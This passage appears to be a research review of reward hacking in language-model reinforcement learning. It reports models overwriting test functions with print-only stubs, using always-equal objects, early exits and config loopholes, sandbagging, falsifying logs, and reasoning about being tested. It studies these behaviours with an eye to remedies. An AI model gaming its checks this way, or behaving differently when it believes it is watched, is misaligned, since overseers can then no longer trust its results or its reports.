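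In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then declined. The counselling benchmark score, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell from 3.69 at the best checkpoint to 3.37 at step 200. The story benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100. Because checkpoint scores are noisy, the highest one usually overstates the true peak, so part of each fall may come from choosing the highest score as the starting point.

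The changes in the outputs are harder to dismiss. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Such habits appeared even in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named the website the story prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

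There is no obvious moment when such a policy starts to hack. A single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, but the policy begins too many replies this way. This drift continued while the average benchmark score was still improving. The stories are also partly a case of collapse, because the model's output became less varied while its reward rose.

Correcting the reward model did not prevent this when Baldo and colleagues tried it. They built about 15,000 new comparisons that favoured counselling replies without the discovered habits, added them to roughly 30,000 original examples, and trained a new reward model. In the next run, the reward again rose while the benchmark score peaked and then fell, but most of the habits were different. The new and old reward models had almost the same test-set accuracy (78.6 and 78.5 percent), which did not indicate how well either would hold up under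 training.

Their own remedy worked better. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of rollouts and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favour. With these penalties, the counselling score was 3.80 at step 200. The system added its last penalty at step 187, which suggests that new habits kept appearing throughout the run. However, it could add only one penalty at a time, so a late penalty may target a habit that began much earlier.

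### Fast, slow and absent hacking in programming tasks

In the overwrite-tests environment, Qwen3-4B can replace the function that checks its solution, much as the models in Wu and Tang's experiment could. Before training, it hacks or tries to hack in 0.09 percent of responses, or about once every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. Hacking becomes common after 80 to 100 steps. At the end of a 200-step run, the model hacks in about 79 percent of its responses to evaluation problems, and in another 14 percent it replaces the tests even though its solution is correct.

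Other researchers tried hard to get models to hack and mostly failed. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of weakness in their tests. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the weakness. The group trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and varied the number of turns, the mix of weaknesses and the training settings. Unless the prompt explicitly told the models to look for hacks, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all.

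EleutherAI measured hacking as the reward from weak tests minus the reward from secure ones. In the published run, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that slow growth was partly an artefact, because many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. A growing difference between the two rewards therefore doesn't establish that a model has adopted a new strategy.

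The overwrite-tests result also involves Qwen3 models, so this family can evidently learn to reward hack. One likely difference is that a single loophole works on every problem there, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. With 26 kinds of weakness, a successful trick helps on only a small part of the training set, unless the model generalises from one trick to others.

EleutherAI's follow-up experiment suggests that Qwen3 generalises less in this respect than GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. The group fine-tuned models from both families on 371 examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 other kinds. Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar ability when the prompt asked for hacks, each finding about 35 percent. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen3 in under 5 percent. The experiment supports the explanation only indirectly, because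 it used supervised training and a larger Qwen3 model than the reinforcement learning runs did.

These negative results are evidence against the idea that any long run with a flawed reward soon ends in hacking. They are weaker evidence that hacking would never have appeared, because EleutherAI could only study runs of a feasible length, and a share that rises slowly may still increase sharply later.

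### Hacking seeded by earlier training

A model's earlier training can determine whether it is able to learn a hack at all. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two program files. A model could either solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or its test. The researchers first trained eight models directly with GRPO, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the task despite the open loophole.

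The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. O4-mini had sometimes cheated without being prompted to when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the proxy tests, as is common practice, and about 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, several began to exploit the tests within about 100 steps, and two models with seven and eight billion parameters ended up hacking more than 96 percent of the time. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. Khalifa and colleagues also removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that had exceeded 96 percent, and repeated the same reinforcement learning.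 Its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles without exploiting the tests.

Both versions of this model would have looked honest at the start of reinforcement learning, because their rates of hacking were too low to see on a chart. But one version was more likely to hack than the other, and this difference decided the outcome.

A further experiment varied the proportion of hacks in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. In all three small models, hacking began earlier with 10 or 20 percent hacks than with 5 percent. In Llama3.2-3B, the hacking rate reached about 80 percent at every proportion, and only the timing differed. The growth equation predicts this pattern when the starting share changes. It does not predict the result in the two Qwen models, where hacking levelled off lower in the 5 percent condition (at about 19 percent in one of them,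 against 45 to 52 percent with more hacks).

The proportion of hacks among the solutions seems to matter more than the number of hacks. Llama3.2-3B hacked less than 20 percent of the time after seeing nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but about 80 percent of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000.

### When honest improvement runs out

Honest improvement delays a takeover by a reward hack because it narrows the reward gap between the hack and honest attempts, but the gap stops narrowing when the improvement stops. If the hack always passes and honest attempts level off at a 50 percent success rate, the gap stays at 0.5 however long training continues. If they level off at 90 percent, the gap is 0.1 and the takeover takes five times as long. A policy that has stopped improving at a hard task is therefore more vulnerable to a takeover than one that has nearly mastered an easy task.

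In the main run of Beigi and colleagues, the gold pass rate peaked near 49 percent before sustained hacking began, which fits this account. But the order alone can't show that the end of honest progress caused hacking to take over, because the hack may have been spreading slowly all along.

In Khalifa and colleagues' runs, some models began hacking after their honest performance had levelled off, while others switched from correct solutions to hacks. A plateau in honest performance cannot fully explain the second group's switch, because their earlier method still worked.

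A model that has plateaued while solving problems honestly also does not necessarily start hacking, at least over a few hundred steps. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a shortcut that gave the reward without solving the problem. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the shortcut, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

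If the batch settings count rollouts, each step used 2,048 of them, so the policy had made about 100,000 attempts by step 50. That is four to five times as many as in the overwrite-tests runs when hacking became common, even though those runs took 80 to 100 steps to reach that point.

Deng and colleagues then trained the model briefly on clean data, identified the main directions in which its weights moved, and kept only the part of each later update that lay along those directions. With one direction, the policy did not reach the hacking regime within 400 steps. With five or ten, it remained free of hacking until step 200. The true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53 after both one and two passes, so honest performance had stopped improving while the shortcut offered far more reward.

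This is a preliminary study of a single model. The restriction did not remove the shortcut's reward advantage, so a policy that is still honest at step 200 may only be moving towards the shortcut more slowly.

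## Abandoned strategies that return

A model may still be able to use a strategy that has stopped appearing in its rollouts. With 256 rollouts per step, a strategy that the model has a 0.5 percent chance of using in each rollout will be missing from more than a quarter of the steps by chance.

Training also removes a losing strategy slowly. If a strategy earns less than its rival, the reward gap in the growth equation is negative, and the strategy's share falls along the same curve it would otherwise have climbed. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a gap of −0.2, the share takes about 470 steps to fall from 10 to 1 percent, and another 4,500 to reach 0.1 percent. If the gap then changes sign but keeps its size, the share climbs back in the same number of steps. Under the logistic law, each tenfold fall takes only about 23 steps, so how much of an abandoned strategy survives depends largely on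 the algorithm.

A model can also keep the skills that an abandoned strategy requires. To overwrite a test function, for example, it has to write valid code, give the function the right name and know roughly what a test looks like. It practices most of these skills when it programs honestly, so it can go a long time without overwriting a test and still be able to do it.

### A return under a constant reward

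Wu and Tang observed a behaviour that faded and came back while the reward stayed the same. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (four billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (three billion) on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Both models date from late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so any reward hacking probably came from the experiment.

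The prompt contained the problem and the first line of the required function, but no mention that the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. An attempt received a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

The runs went through three phases, in the same order for both models and all five random seeds:

- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many attempts rewrote the tests from the very first step, but most of these hacks failed. In one example from step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a function to check whether two strings were one edit apart, then added three tests of its own. Its function failed the third, so the attempt scored 0.5.
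- **Steps 10 to 25.** The models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
- **Step 25 onwards.** The models rewrote the tests again, but the new test functions only printed a success message. An example from step 100 never calls the solution it is supposed to test, and it earned the full 3.5.

After training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9 percent of its attempts at test problems and Llama in 78.9 percent. When the researchers withdrew permission to alter tests, the models solved 1.2 and 1.9 percent of the problems, respectively, compared with 15.2 and 6.8 percent for the same models trained without that permission.

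The scoring rule helps explain both changes of direction. Failed hacks and failed solutions both score 0.5 if they compile, so the models had a reason to switch to honest solving only because it sometimes worked. If 15 percent of honest attempts succeed, their average score is about 0.95, which is more than the 0.5 for a hack that always fails but far less than the 3.5 for one that always works. Competition between three strategies under one reward could therefore produce the whole sequence, much as hacking followed honest solving in some of Geodesic's simulations.

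Wu and Tang suggest that the models also learned during the honest phase what a passable output looks like, which made their later hacks more effective. But the print-only hack could also have been present at a low rate from the start and grown unnoticed. Counting print-only rewrites separately over the first 25 steps would help distinguish these explanations.

### What brings the hacking back

Wu and Tang think the models returned to hacking because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. In the first of two tests of this explanation, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

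This fits how GRPO compares attempts, since a hack gains little or nothing when most of its group has solved the problem. But easier problems may also change the model's behaviour in other ways, so the second test is more informative. The researchers kept the easier problems and limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 of the 256 rollouts down to 10. In both models, lower limits led to a shorter honest phase and earlier successful hacking.

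The limit did not apply to hacks, so it directly favored them over honest solutions. The experiment therefore shows that the amount of honest reinforcement affects when hacking takes over, but not that Phi-4-mini would have stayed honest indefinitely without the limit. A working hack still earned 3 points more than failure on any problem the model could not solve, so hacking might have spread in a longer run.

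### Is a 15-step retreat a settled period?

The honest phase is hard to call settled. It lasted 15 steps, or 3,840 rollouts, fewer than half of what DAPO generates in one rollout step. The learning rate warmed up over the first ten steps, so the honest phase coincides with the first 15 steps at the full learning rate. Training was probably still shifting the policy between the available strategies. The rebound is good evidence that a kind of behaviour can fade and return under a constant reward, but it is weak evidence about whether a policy that has been stable for a thousand steps will do the same.

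Longer training under a constant reward has worsened performance outside language models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repaired flawed reward functions, then held them constant and trained new policies on them for longer than the runs used during the repair. The new policies still performed almost optimally in simulated traffic control and pandemic response, but performance in a glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. The deterioration need not mean that an old strategy returned, since a newly discovered one could have the same effect.

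### Penalising the "shortcut" direction

Wu and Tang also tried to use the model's internal activations to prevent the rebound. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed in whether the speaker took a shortcut. In one pair, a support worker rated on closed tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. For 60 of the pairs, they subtracted the activations for the honest sentence from those for the shortcut sentence, then averaged the differences. The average is a direction in activation space, and a rollout's *shortcut score* measures how far its activations point in that direction.

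The score separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 97, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

The remedy, *Advantage Modification*, changes the reward before GRPO compares the attempts. If a rollout's shortcut score is z standard deviations above its group's average, the better version of the method multiplies its reward by

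1 − a / (1 + exp(−z))

where a sets the strength of the penalty. Rollouts at or below the average keep their full reward. With a = 1, a successful hack one standard deviation above the average earns about 0.9 instead of 3.5, which is still more than an honest failure. With a = 2, it earns about −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0 to 24.9 percent when the researchers raised a from 1 to 2. At the higher setting the method does more than discount a hack, because it makes the hack worse than failing.

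The table compares this with a version that subtracts a penalty from the reward, and with two other remedies. One removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generates its attempts. The other penalises attempts that a separate language model judges to be hacks. "Solved" is the share of LeetCode test problems the model solves when it does not have permission to change the tests.

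| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut penalty, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut penalty, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
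| No permission to change tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Among the remedies, the multiplied penalty had the lowest hacking rate and the highest honest success rate. It reduced hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B.

Even so, the remedy left far more hacking than training without the permission did, possibly because the penalty depends on the group's average. When every response in a group is a hack, those below the average still earn 3.5, so the penalty is weakest when hacking is already dominant. The penalty could also favour hacks with low shortcut scores. The hacking rate was measured after 200 steps, so such hacks might still spread in a longer run.

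The paper also leaves unclear where the method reads the activations. According to its description, the method reads them at the last word of the prompt, where all attempts at the same problem should have the same score. The comparison within a group needs scores that differ, so the activations presumably have to come from the response.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* constrains how the model processes the prompt by adding a KL penalty on its predictions of the prompt's words, but not on its response. In three tasks, this kept the hacking rate below 3 percent, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100 percent. The tasks differ from Wu and Tang's, so these figures don't establish which remedy is better.

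### Returns after a change of reward

Beigi and colleagues studied cases in which a change of reward caused an abandoned strategy to return. They copied their programming model at about step 180, when it hacked in 40 percent of its attempts and the rate was still rising. They continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling the model that anything had changed.

In one branch, the researchers switched to the gold reward, which rewards only solutions that pass the full set of tests. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, and the share of fully correct solutions recovered towards 49 percent. But the probe score, which measures whether the model can explain sample hacks when asked, stayed near 0.73.

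In another branch, the researchers used the gold reward for 80 steps and then restored the flawed one. Sustained hacking resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the original start.

The comparison between 22 and 164 steps needs care because hacking had fallen to 3 percent but never disappeared. According to the paper, the hacking rate in the main run rose over the final 60 steps. If that run ended near step 200, the rise began near step 140 and took about 24 steps to reach the 25 percent threshold. In that case, the second climb was about as fast as the first, and hacking reached the threshold sooner mainly because the long period before the first climb was not repeated.

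Beigi and colleagues consider the quick return consistent with the model's surviving knowledge of hacks. A simpler explanation is that training could reinforce the surviving 3 percent of hacks as soon as the flawed reward came back. Both explanations may be right, and the branch with random rewards could be used to test whether the knowledge matters. In that branch, each attempt received a random score between 0 and 1. Over 70 steps, the probe score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15, its level in an honest model, while the rate of hack-like outputs stayed between 4 and 7 percent. If the researchers restored the flawed reward in this branch, the hacking rate would start about as low as it did after the gold reward, but the model would retain much less knowledge of hacks. A slower return to hacking would be evidence that the knowledge matters.

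It is also uncertain why the knowledge faded. The researchers conclude that a coherent reward preserves it and an incoherent one lets it decay. But random updates may have made the model worse at explaining code in general. The gold reward may have kept the probe score high because it trains the model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, which is one of the abilities the score measures.

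In three more branches, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes and left one open. The loopholes were:

- an object that counts as equal to any answer;
- a command that ends the program early;
- a configuration file that controls how the tests run.

After 60 steps, the model used the open loophole in 61, 49 and 54 percent of its attempts in the three branches. These hacks made up 85 to 91 percent of all hacks in each branch, so the total hacking rate was between 54 and 72 percent, higher than before the researchers closed any loophole. Fixing the most common hack may therefore eliminate that hack without a lasting fall in the total. The model also got better at explaining the open loophole 12 to 17 steps before it used that loophole more.

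These branches show that good behaviour under a corrected reward, even for 80 steps, is weak evidence that the model will behave well if the flaw returns. They are not examples of a settled policy changing on its own, because hacking was still increasing at step 180 and the researchers changed the reward in each branch.

### The policy cliff

The gold reward removed almost all the reward a hack could get. Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that even a tiny change in reward can greatly change the best policy.

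The argument treats each word as an action and each partial response as a state. It assumes that the sets of states and actions are compact, that rewards and transitions are continuous, and that later rewards count for less by a discount factor g below 1. A finite vocabulary and a maximum response length satisfy the first two assumptions automatically. Under these assumptions:

- If the reward changes by at most e, the best achievable value of any action changes by at most e/(1 − g).
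- If every state has one best action, both under the current reward and under all sufficiently similar rewards, the best policy also changes continuously.
- If two or more actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small bonus can make one of them the only best action. A policy that divided its choices equally among m tied actions then has to move (m − 1)/m of its probability, which is half for two actions and 90 percent for ten.

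Ties are plausible because, as the survey by Wang and colleagues argues, proxy rewards often give the same score to very different behaviours.

An entropy bonus makes the best policy change continuously with reward, rather than jump when a small reward change breaks a tie. Suppose two responses tie and one then earns 0.001 more reward. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy chooses the favoured response every time. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.01, it chooses that response about 52.5 percent of the time, and with a weight of 0.0001, more than 99.99 percent of the time, so the change can still be very steep. A KL penalty can smooth the change in the same way.

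Xu's bound on the size of the change also becomes infinite as g approaches 1. GRPO gives every word in a response the same credit, which corresponds to g = 1, so the bound is of little use for typical runs.

The theory describes the best policy but not how quickly training reaches it. Suppose two strategies each start with half the rollouts, and the learning rate in the growth equation is 0.5. With a reward gap of 0.2, the better strategy reaches 90 percent of rollouts in about 66 steps. With a gap of 0.001, it takes about 13,000 steps. A sudden jump in the best policy can therefore appear in training as slow drift. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out training dynamics and suggests that noise in real training may push a fragile policy from one strategy to another.

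None of the returns described above requires a policy cliff to explain it. The reward in Wu and Tang's runs never changed, and a working hack earned several times as much as an average honest attempt, so the two were not nearly tied. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the gold reward, hacks that had earned at least 0.8 earned less than 0.1. Closing loopholes fits the theory better, because the three kinds of hack may have been nearly tied beforehand. But the hacks that were closed off lost most of their reward, and ordinary competition between strategies would also shift the policy to the one left open.

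The theory also covers every possible policy, whereas training can only reach policies the model is able to carry out. Under the flawed tests, a correct solution and a perfect hack both earn full marks, so in theory a bonus of 0.001 for real solutions would make honest solving the single best policy. But the model solved only about half the problems. On the rest it could only hack or fail, and such a small bonus would change nothing. Tiny corrections are more likely to work on problems the model already solves reliably.

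Xu also reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Separate reward models scored its responses to safety, human-values and general prompts. A slight modification to the safety reward model led to marked differences on several benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. These results are suggestive, but the experiment compares one trained model per condition, and two runs with identical rewards can also end differently. It is also unclear how much the "slight" modification changed the rewards.

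### Alternating objectives

If a developer alternates between two objectives that favour different strategies, the policy might keep switching strategies. This is a conjecture, since the rebound branch of Beigi and colleagues covered only one cycle, from a flawed reward to a gold one and back.

The growth equation gives a rough idea of what repeated cycles would do. Suppose hacking starts at 10 percent of rollouts, the learning rate is 0.5, and hacking earns 0.5 more than honest solving under one objective and 0.5 less under the other.

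| Steps before each change of objective | Range of the hacking share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% to 12.5% |
| 25 | 10% to 45% |
| 50 | 10% to 89% |

Even when the total number of steps under each objective is the same, rapid alternation acts almost like training on the average of the two objectives, while slow alternation allows enough time for each strategy to become dominant.

If the conjecture is right, the outcome also depends on whether the model can infer the current objective from the prompt. If it can, it may learn a separate strategy for each objective and stop switching from one training phase to the next. If it cannot, and the objectives conflict, each phase would partly overwrite the strategy learned in the previous one. If one strategy does well under both objectives, training would not favor switching.

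The model in the rebound branch had no cue in the prompt, and hacking and honest solving did conflict, so the fall and return of hacking fit the conjecture. A proper test would repeat the cycle several times without a cue and several times with a line in the prompt that identifies the current reward. If the conjecture is right, hacking should rise and fall with each change of reward when there is no cue, but with the cue the model should eventually hack only when the line identifies the flawed reward.

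## Stable behaviour with changing reasoning

A policy can keep the same strategy while the reasoning behind it changes. For example, a model might tell a user that its program still fails one test. At an early checkpoint it does this because the user needs to know, and at a later one because it expects a hidden check to reveal the failure. The message and the reward are the same, so a chart of strategy shares shows no drift. But the two checkpoints could behave differently on a task where the model expects no hidden check.

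### Two kinds of reasoning, one reward

An outcome-based reward depends only on the final answer, or on the state of the files when the model stops. In their survey, Wang and colleagues point out that careful deduction and a lucky guess with a fabricated derivation therefore earn the same reward. Better tests would not remove this problem, because both answers are right and even a perfect answer checker would give them full marks.

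GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before a success. When two kinds of reasoning succeed equally often, it does not favour either one, so the share of each can drift even after the behaviour has settled.

Reward favours one kind of reasoning over another if it succeeds more often. Geodesic suggest that this might work against dishonest motives, because a model that only pretends to cooperate has some chance of defecting. If these defections lower its average reward by 0.02, then under the growth equation with a learning rate of 0.5, the dishonest reasoning would take about 660 steps to fall from 50% of rollouts to 10%. If the model never defects during training, the reward does not select against the dishonest reasoning.

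### Cognition that agrees in training and differs elsewhere

Geodesic also simulated an exact tie. Their policy is a mixture of three patterns of cognition, a term that covers both a model's internal computation and its written reasoning:

- Ineffective cognition usually fails, in training and elsewhere.
- Aligned cognition usually succeeds in both.
- Misaligned cognition succeeds as often as aligned cognition in training but usually fails elsewhere.

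Training changes only the weights of the three patterns. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Geodesic's simulation. Suppose "usually" means 90 percent of the time, and ineffective cognition starts with 90 percent of the weight. In run A, aligned cognition starts with 6 percent and misaligned cognition with 4 percent. In run B, these two shares are swapped.

| Weight of ineffective cognition | Success in training, both runs | Success elsewhere, run A | Success elsewhere, run B |
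|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 15% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 22% |
| 2% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 85% | 14% |

The training curves are identical because the aligned and misaligned patterns behave the same way in training. Outside training, a starting difference of two percentage points grows to about 70. In run B, success outside training rises and then falls, while success in training only rises. Between the last two rows, success in training changes by about one point, which would look like a settled policy on most charts. Over the same stretch, the weight of aligned cognition in run B falls from about 10 to 6 percent.

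Geodesic's own runs had the same outcome. Three runs with different starting splits were indistinguishable in training, and only the one that started with more aligned than misaligned cognition did well outside it. The result follows from the simulation's assumptions, so it is evidence that the problem is possible, but not that language models have it. A real model may also act from several motives at once, and these may change during training, whereas each pattern in the simulation is fixed.

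### Models built as mixtures

Barzdukas and colleagues, whose proposition explains why an early lead can decide between tied strategies, built language models to resemble such mixtures. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, and used the same multiple-choice science questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B".

They then wrote responses for two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, so it is easy to count how often the model follows each policy. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,500 responses, four for each of 375 questions. Afterwards it answered as each character about half the time.

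Next, they trained the model with GRPO on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on those labelled B. It could evidently still answer the B questions, since it answered the same ones when they were labelled A. The result was similar for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

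Another experiment used the language of the reasoning instead of a name. When the model reasoned in English, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and when it reasoned in Chinese, it did the opposite. The researchers trained it for 200 steps on questions labelled B and scored only the final answer.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in Chinese, label B (trained) | 42% | 97% |
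| Reasons in Chinese, label A (not trained) | 40% | 95% |
| Correct, label B | 38% | 87% |
| Correct, label A | 55% | 11% |

The reward did not directly depend on the language of the reasoning, but training still changed that language almost completely, even on questions outside the training set. English reasoning earned less reward because it led to refusals on the trained questions.

The experiment closest to a tie used years as labels. Each of three policies answers questions up to its own cut-off year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. Their shares of the fine-tuning data were 80, 15 and 5 percent, respectively. The researchers then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer. The reward could not distinguish these two policies, although they differ on questions labelled 2026. The 2025 policy ended with 81 percent of responses and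 the 2026 policy with at most 19 percent. The ratio between them therefore rose from three to one in the fine-tuning data to at least four to one, as the proposition predicts.

Another round of training, on questions labelled 2026, raised the 2026 policy to 96 percent. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the three policies answers them. A developer who kept retraining on the latest tasks would fix each year's failure, but the model would still fail on the next year's tasks.

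Barzdukas and colleagues describe these models as deliberately artificial, and the explicit labels separate the policies much more cleanly than is likely in an ordinary model. When they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, training on one set still reduced accuracy on the other to zero. The model could presumably tell the sets apart by their content. A deployed model may be able to tell tests from real use in the same way.

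### Awareness of tests during a real run

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on that recognition. Most measurements of evaluation awareness over training cover only what the model says.

The best-known measurement comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers ran alignment tests on two checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 model. This part was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. Between the two checkpoints, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment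 test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about these results, Hobbhahn describes the checkpoints only as early and late in a larger run. Without step or rollout counts, we cannot say how fast awareness rose or whether it was still rising at the end.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the same run more closely in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They measured *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capabilities tests, whereas stated awareness of alignment tests stayed at zero on the capabilities tests. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

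The clearest known case of changing reasoning with stable behaviour comes from a test in which the model fills in a private survey that affects its powers in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board that will deny upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The misaligned action is to falsify the copy. During the training run, the model reasoned more and more about oversight and about what the test might reward. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but stayed high, with no significant net change.

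Incentives also affected the reasoning. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over the run in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

Reasoning and behaviour did not keep this relationship through later training. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 model that OpenAI released.

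| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not stated | Not stated |

The table shows that the amount of metagaming at one stage is a poor predictor of the amount at the next. It does not show drift under constant conditions, because the training objective changed between these two models.

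Whether awareness of being tested causes better behaviour probably depends on the model. Hobbhahn reports that deleting statements of this awareness from a model's reasoning made covert actions more common, and inserting them made covert actions rarer. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of editing had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. According to a comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, safety training may have reduced o3's reward hacking mostly for the right reasons, but partly by teaching it to behave well when it noticed an alignment test.

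### Misalignment that accompanies reward hacking

A model that learns a new strategy on one kind of task may also change on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained models in programming environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. Models that learned to reward hack in these environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In terms of Geodesic's simulation, rewarding a hack may strengthen whatever cognition tends to produce it, and that cognition may then affect other tasks.

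Outside researchers cannot inspect Anthropic's models or training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their programming problems had the same three loopholes as the original experiment. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, the model learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt did not mention them.

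Most models in the prompted runs learned to hack despite the instruction. In the runs with documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did not. The table gives the Olmo models' misalignment rates in those runs. "Frame Colleague" is one of six tests, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Run | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
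|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

A single test accounts for most of the misalignment in three of the four runs, and its result varies widely between seeds, so the misalignment is hard to describe as a general change in character.

The comparison with models that did not hack weakens the result further. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the loopholes closed, Olmo 32B was significantly less misaligned than when it could hack, but the 7B model still drifted slightly towards misalignment. The documents alone also raised two models' misalignment scores before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to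 hack and its misalignment score fell.

The replication is therefore good evidence that wider misalignment can accompany reward hacking, and fairly good evidence that it often doesn't, at least in open models of up to 120 billion parameters. It provides little evidence about the effects of further training, because in most runs the researchers tested a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. In several long runs, the reward later collapsed to almost zero before the model learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this, and it is unclear whether misalignment would follow the same pattern.

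### Written reasoning, judges and activations

Written reasoning and judges' scores are imperfect evidence of what a model computes, which is the main reason to doubt all these measurements. The original judges in the replication counted gibberish and confusion from small models as misalignment. Such a judge would make a collapsing policy appear to be turning malicious. Golechha and colleagues replaced these judges with a stricter one.

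The meaning of words in the reasoning can change too. In the OpenAI run, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer more often to oversight outside the task's story. Counting fixed keywords would not separate this change from a change in how often the model thought about oversight. The transcripts are also open to interpretation, and the critical essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether they show metagaming at all.

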